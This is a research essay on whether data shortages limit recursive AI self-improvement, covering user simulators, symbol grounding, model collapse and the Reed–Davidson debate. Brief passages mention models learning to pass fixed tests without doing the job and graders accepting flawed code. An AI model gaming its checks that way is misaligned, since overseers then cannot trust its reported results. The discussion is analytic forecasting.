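Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether practice with simulated users helps an assistant work with real people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users, then asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. An assistant trained against an ordinary language model told to act like a user won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. One trained against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat won 58%.

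In automated tests, making the fine-tuned simulator larger produced better assistants, but making the role-playing one larger did not. The useful practice therefore depended on real conversations, though the researchers had to collect those only once and could then generate as much practice as they liked. They warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. A model trained on how people answered the chatbots of 2023 may not accurately predict how they would answer a very different one.

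Role-playing models seem to fail as substitutes for people because they are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of the same AI service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never wrote a short message. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to real users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Instructions to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic but lowered one simulator's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

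Simulators can also push back for the wrong reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that 20.5% of real users who replied pushed back after a chatbot challenged their opinion, and 8.2% did so after it agreed with them. A simulator built on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. An AI that practised with it would learn that people object to errors, when real users objected more to disagreement. Two simulators built on Claude models came closer to people in this respect, but pushed back much too often overall. AI models assigned all of the study's labels, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

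An imperfect simulator may be good enough for comparing assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that, in mathematics tutoring and help with writing documents, results from simulators with detailed user profiles correlated above 0.7 with people's own ratings, at 3% of the cost of asking people. But in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's measured success rate changed by up to nine percentage points when they changed only the model that played the customer. The simulated results were also much further from reality for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. An AI that practised only with simulators could therefore become good with some groups of people without detecting that it was failing others.

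To simulate a long relationship, a model must imitate a particular person, which is harder than imitating an average customer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that simulated averages can match human ones even when the variation between simulated people is wrong. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models given a lot of information about one real individual, and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the real people's. It also cites an earlier study in which twins based on two-hour interviews reached 85% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers when they retook the survey. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a twin can get many survey answers right just by giving the most common answer.

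Errors can also build up over time. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulations became less accurate the further their starting opinions were from those of real people. If a simulated friend had a 1% chance each day of reacting in a way that sent the relationship off course, and nothing corrected it, only about 2.6% of simulated friendships would stay on course for a year. Few researchers have checked how serious this problem is in practice. Most studies assume that a simulated person stays equally realistic throughout a conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

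### Social skills in AI research

Most of these difficulties apply to an AI that has to get on with the public, which is not an AI researcher's job. Suh and colleagues found that practice with realistic users rather than role-players made the most difference to creative writing and other open-ended tasks, and no significant difference to mathematics or coding. Their assistants were small and did nothing like a research project, so this is only indirect evidence. But it fits a commenter's argument, in reply to the forum post, that a lack of data on dealing with people matters mostly for alignment (whether an AI acts as people want) and hardly at all for capability.

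Research does require some social skills, such as working out what a vague request means, explaining results, dividing up work with colleagues and arguing for a share of the chips. Present models already do the first two to some extent, using what they learned from text and conversations with users. After full automation, most of an AI's colleagues would be other AIs, which can practise working together at machine speed. The persuasion experiments suggest that an AI could argue at least competently for more chips in writing. An AI company also has to find out what customers will pay for, but its AI can improve a training algorithm without knowing that.

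Trust is harder to speed up. A director might let a new AI run a small experiment on its first day, but hand over a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars only after three months of reliable work. The AI can't shorten those months by thinking faster or arguing better, because the director wants to see what it does over time. The company could choose to take the risk earlier. If a better model arrived every month, each model would have a successor before it finished its three months, and the director would have to choose between the latest model and one with a track record.

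## Why knowledge has to be checked against the world

A director who makes a new AI prove itself for three months relies on its results rather than its opinion of itself. An AI that trains its own successor also needs results to find out whether the successor is better. Some writers think that only the world outside the machine can provide these results, so an AI in a sealed data centre would not improve itself much. They often call what such an AI lacks "grounding". The term is also used in an older philosophical dispute about meaning, which is less relevant to self-improvement than it might seem.

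### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would face a similar problem, because every definition would lead only to more Chinese words. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, according to *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015). *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares a machine with ungrounded symbols to a book, whose words mean something only to its readers.

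Harnad's argument was about symbolic AI, programs that manipulate words and formulas by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he thought the problem was solvable. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes a solution in which a system uses its senses to tell things apart and sort them into categories, which give meaning to a small set of basic words. It can then define the rest by combining those words. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description alone.

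Researchers disagree about whether anyone has solved the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol comes to be about anything. The AI researcher Luc Steels argued that it was to some extent solved, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025). *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the problem ill-posed because it assumes a mistaken theory of how symbols work. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) finds that none of the proposed solutions really answers the question.

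Language models revived the dispute because they learn mostly from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that text is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols. One can reply that people wrote the text about the world, so its patterns reflect the world's patterns, and that many models now also train on images. Tests can't easily settle the matter. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* tested whether models could construct a meaning for an invented word, "kluben". A good answer shows that a model can use a new word sensibly, but someone could accept that and still think the model's words are ungrounded.

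This report doesn't need to settle the dispute about meaning, because knowing what a word means is different from knowing whether a claim is true. An engineer who understands the word "bridge" perfectly can still design one that falls down. Self-improvement needs an external signal, meaning information about success or failure that comes from outside the model. AlphaGo Zero had no concept of a board or an opponent in any ordinary sense, but the result of each game gave it such a signal.

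### Marking one's own work

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain solvent is harmless. It writes 1,000 safety guides, throws out the ones that contradict what it has learned, and trains its successor on the rest. The successor will make the same error with more confidence.

In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work. They found that the more reliable the signal, the stronger the improvement researchers have demonstrated. They also cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback mostly can't correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency and style, and did much less to make the translations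 faithful to the original.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that gains from revision usually stop after a few rounds, and that models often fail to fix an error even when shown where it is. Some of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better.

A model can still teach itself something when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Factoring a large number may take days, but multiplying the factors together confirms the answer instantly. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction still helps somewhat when the model can refer back to explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Self-correction doesn't help with the solvent, because rereading can't reveal what the solvent does to a liver.

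### Model collapse

Training on unchecked output can also destroy knowledge the model already had. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who called this model collapse, found that models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety, starting with the rarest material.

Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency correctly. It writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, which learns the frequencies in those documents exactly. On average one of them mentions the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none does. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model learns about the disease. If at least one document does mention it, there is a similar risk that it disappears in the next round. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

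Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned this into a general result. He describes the training data for each new model as a mixture:

training data = α × data from the world + (1 − α) × output of the previous model

Here α is the share that comes from outside. Zenil argues that two things go wrong as α approaches zero. The model's output loses variety, as in the disease example, until only the most common kinds remain. Its picture of the world also drifts. If m is the average of some quantity in the model's output, such as the age at which people in its stories marry, then

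next m = (1 − α) × m + α × true value + error

The error comes from finite samples and imperfect training. When α is zero, nothing pulls m back towards the true value, so the errors add up as in a random walk. After 100 rounds, m is typically about 10 times as far off as after one round, and after 10,000 rounds about 100 times. If 10% of the data comes from the world, the typical distance from the true value in the same equation stays below about 2.3 times the error of a single round, however many rounds are run.

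Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because models that learn only from one another still form a closed loop, though they may lose variety more slowly than a single model would. Zenil also cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory under which processing data can never add information about where the data came from. A model that has lost a fact about the world can't recover it by studying its own output. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats collapse as a separate obstacle from poor self-assessment, because collapse would affect even a model that understood itself perfectly.

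### When the result applies

Zenil concludes that models trained by current methods can't improve themselves indefinitely, and that the "singularity" is not near without a different approach, but his mathematics doesn't fully support this conclusion.

Zenil's result requires the share of outside data to fall towards zero. He thinks self-improvement implies this kind of autonomy, but companies pursuing recursive self-improvement don't have to stop collecting data. In his idealized case, where the model can represent anything, any constant share of outside data above zero eventually brings the model to the truth. With a 10% share, 90% of the initial gap has closed after 22 rounds. A company can also mix its old human text into every round, which teaches the model no new facts but does stop the drift.

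The result also gives little information about how fast collapse happens. If the model in the disease example wrote a million documents per round, about 1,000 would mention the disease. It would then take around 2,900 rounds for the chance that the disease had vanished from the documents to pass 50%. An intelligence explosion of a few dozen model generations would be over long before that, so collapse can be certain in the long run and still be too slow to affect it.

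Most importantly, nothing in the closed loop separates good output from bad, but in some fields an added checker can. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 attempted proofs, a proof checker accepts three, and the successor trains on those three. The successor will probably be better at writing proofs, even though no new human data went in. Tests can check computer programs in the same way, and the rules can check results in games. Zenil acknowledges that his impossibility result doesn't cover systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment".

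This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The axioms of geometry already determine every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds no information in the technical sense, though finding one can take centuries. The inequality limits what an isolated AI could learn about unobserved facts, but not how good it could become at working out the consequences of the information it already has.

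Zenil replies that perfect checkers don't exist in open-ended fields. A checker that is itself a trained model can drift along with the model it judges, and if the checker is a simple fixed test, the model will learn to pass it without doing the job. He recommends systems that look for the shortest program that could have generated their data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, such a system finds the rule for even numbers and can recover the missing 10 and 12. This works only where a simple rule exists, which may not be the case for people's taste in furniture.

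AI research falls between geometry and furniture in how much it has to be checked against the world. If an AI invents a new training algorithm, it can train a small model and measure how well that model predicts text it has never seen. The result doesn't depend on what the AI expected, and the test runs inside the data centre. So an AI doing AI research is not in Zenil's closed loop. But predicting text well is only a stand-in for what the company wants, which may be a better scientist or lawyer.

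### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, built an argument on that gap. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce an AI superior to people in every field. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His premises are:

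1. Getting good at most tasks takes practice at those tasks. Reed notes that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. By its account, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed weakness.
2. AI companies lack the records that their models would need for practice. The internet is full of computer code, and code is the finished work itself. For most other jobs it has descriptions and advice, which is like having chess commentary without the games.
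3. Better learning can't make up for missing records. An AI that learns 1,000 times as much from each example still learns nothing from no examples.
4. An AI can't reliably judge its own success at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, according to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.
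5. A simulation can't supply preferences that nobody has revealed yet. Reed takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out information that no planner could collect in advance. What customers will pay for a new product may not be a fact anywhere until someone offers it to them.

If all this is right, an isolated AI would keep scoring higher on tests it made itself without getting better at the work. It could become generally capable only after companies had used it across the economy, or had rebuilt parts of the economy themselves. Reed makes an exception for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company does this work itself and sees the results.

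To show how much is missing, he asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have needed tens of billions of hours to produce the training data by hand. He thinks most tasks today lack ready-made data in the same way.

He states the premise about missing records too strongly. Hospitals, courts and factories keep enormous archives, and a video of a plumber at work records the work itself rather than a description of it. AI companies don't have most of this material, but getting existing examples from their owners is easier than producing new ones. Some skills also seem to emerge without much direct practice. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI with no professional experience in persuasion outperformed professional canvassers.

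Hayek's point is harder to answer, but it doesn't show how much contact with the world an AI needs. A restaurant owner who moves to a new city doesn't know what people there like to eat either. An experienced owner may find out in a month, while a beginner may go bankrupt first. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and other players ruin it within five minutes. A much better player would also have to revise the plan but might still win.

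Reed argues that AI researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which of two learning methods was better. He is answering a similar objection, that they could invent an excellent method of continual learning, leave the data centre knowing little about the world, and learn everything else as they went. One reader of his essay suggested that general ability might not grow steadily with practice, because neural networks sometimes go quite suddenly from memorizing their examples to solving new ones, an effect called grokking. The reader also thought that companies could get enough data by starting with the industries that are easiest to enter.

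### Davidson's reply

In a September 2026 essay for Forethought on the same problem, Tom Davidson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating.

He mainly argues that people confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both. Researchers developed the Transformer to process text, and the same design then worked for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. An AI in a data centre could therefore develop a learning method by working on programming and mathematics, without being good at plumbing, and the method could later learn plumbing from a modest number of examples.

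This is a good answer to Reed's doubts about continual learning. The researchers would have many different digital tasks, and a few real ones, to test the method on. But the examples may make methods look more transferable than they are, because people forget the ones that didn't spread to other fields. AlphaZero's method also moved between games with exact rules, which is weak evidence that a method would transfer to physical work such as plumbing.

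Davidson then considers what data the explosion itself would need and distinguishes three kinds of shortage: quantity (too little data of a familiar type), quality (too few examples of really good work) and coverage (no examples of some skill).

He isn't worried about the quantity of data, because better software can produce the same ability with less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

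Davidson is more concerned about data quality. Companies have improved their data largely by getting closer to the best human work, for instance by filtering out bad text or hiring experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once the AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them. It would have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, or invent hard problems whose answers it can check. Davidson thinks both are possible but slower than copying. He also suspects that much of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms was progress in data quality. If so, forecasts that extend the trend past human level, including his own, have overestimated the speed of progress.

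A new human-level AI would create a coverage problem for itself when it invented a replacement for the Transformer. It would probably still need far more examples than a person to learn a new idea, and could match human researchers because it had read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about today's methods. There would be no tutorials about its new invention. The AI could write some, but a few papers wouldn't be enough for it to learn from, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. For a while, the AI might even fall below human level at research on its own invention. Davidson calls this setback the paradigm tax.

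To teach an AI a new technique, a company could generate millions of practice examples or improve how the AI learns. Once the AI learned new ideas as efficiently as people do, it would no longer need the extra examples. Until then, the company would have to spend extra time on each new technique or miss the opportunities it offered.

### Whether the delays would stop acceleration

Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He argues that they make every stage harder by about the same amount, so progress would still accelerate.

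Suppose the steps of an explosion would take 100 days, 70 days, 49 days and so on, about 333 days in total. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the total rises to 500 days, but each step still takes 70% as long as the one before.

The argument fails if the data problems get worse with each step. If they made the first step 1.5 times as long, the second 2.1 times and the third 3.1 times, every step would take about 150 days and progress would not accelerate. That is a steep increase, but the 70% figure was generous. On Davidson and Houlden's central estimates, each doubling of software takes only 3% less time than the last, so data problems that grew by a little more than 3% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration.

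I don't think Davidson has shown that the problems would stay the same size. As the AI moved further beyond what people understand, mistakes in the examples it wrote for itself could become harder to catch. But it would also get better at catching them, and the paradigm tax should shrink as its learning improved. The factor of two is his judgement rather than the output of a model. He offers one tentative piece of evidence for a small effect, which is that training data in many areas has already come close to the best human quality and progress there doesn't seem to have slowed.

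All of this concerns what happens after AI can do the research. Davidson agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay that point, because there are many examples of code but few examples of good judgement about which experiments to run.

People who make training data see a similar shortage. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. To build one that teaches a model to resist malicious instructions, he needs experts in attacking AI systems, and he can hire only a limited number. If companies try to go too fast, he warns, "you'll just produce slop". His experience is good evidence that human experts are scarce now. An AI that matched the best of them could ease the shortage by working on thousands of environments at once, but all of those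 environments would then share its blind spots.

The article also describes a catch-22 that sceptics see in synthetic data. A model can't create realistic examples of a messy situation until it understands the situation, and it can't understand the situation without realistic examples. Taken literally, this would make learning anything new impossible. In practice, a learner can start with a rough simulation, try something real, correct the simulation and repeat. The time this takes depends on the number of rounds and the length of each one. Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that developers of these cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but took decades rather than hours because safety and practical considerations slowed every round.

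Reed and Davidson also differ about how many rounds of trial and error would be needed. Davidson's one-year forecast for jobs in competitive industries leaves time for only a few. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, the first attempt to learn from the recordings wouldn't work. Companies would have to find out what was missing and try again, and he thinks such problems would add several years. If each round took six months, there would be time for two under Davidson's forecast and six under Reed's.

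### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues draw a distinction that shows how both men could be right. Narrow capabilities help to improve AI algorithms, while broad capabilities produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is that the sum of two feedback effects exceeds 1, and this depends only on narrow capabilities. An AI could therefore set off that acceleration even if it could not run a restaurant.

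For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum must stay above 1 after adding another term: the percentage change in the effect of efficiency on broad capability when efficiency rises by 1%. This term is negative if better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work, as one would expect if data is the missing ingredient. If the original sum is 1.2 and the new term is −0.3, the total is 0.9, so broad capabilities improve at a falling rate even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

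In this framework, Reed's argument is mostly about broad capabilities, while Davidson's software explosion needs only narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. Their calibration showed that the feedback was still too weak, but it can't test this scenario because it uses a single score for both kinds of capability.

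AI research also includes both kinds. It is easy to check whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but more expensive to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose cost has two parts, only one of which AI can help to reduce. As with Amdahl's law, making one of two equal parts 1,000 times cheaper only about halves the total. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and is then held up by the part that AI can't yet do.

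Reed told Transformer that AI research as a whole has this problem. It involves running huge computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and choosing what to study, and people learn much of this on the job without writing it down. He thinks automated researchers would be worst at coming up with new paradigms. If he is right, even the narrow explosion would stall, and Davidson's learning method might never be developed. Davidson's answer is that a company can directly study the AI's failures in its own research. That should work for running a cluster, where a failure shows up within hours, but it is less convincing for choosing a research direction, where it can take years to find out who was right.

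Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is only trying to score well on benchmarks but discovers a very efficient algorithm for learning during use. The company could then send the AI to learn other jobs, much as Davidson expects.

Davidson's essay suggests an experiment that companies could run well before an intelligence explosion: develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system. If a few examples of each were enough, Davidson's forecast would look much stronger. If every new system needed another week of an engineer's time, as practice environments reportedly do now, a forecast closer to Reed's would be reasonable.
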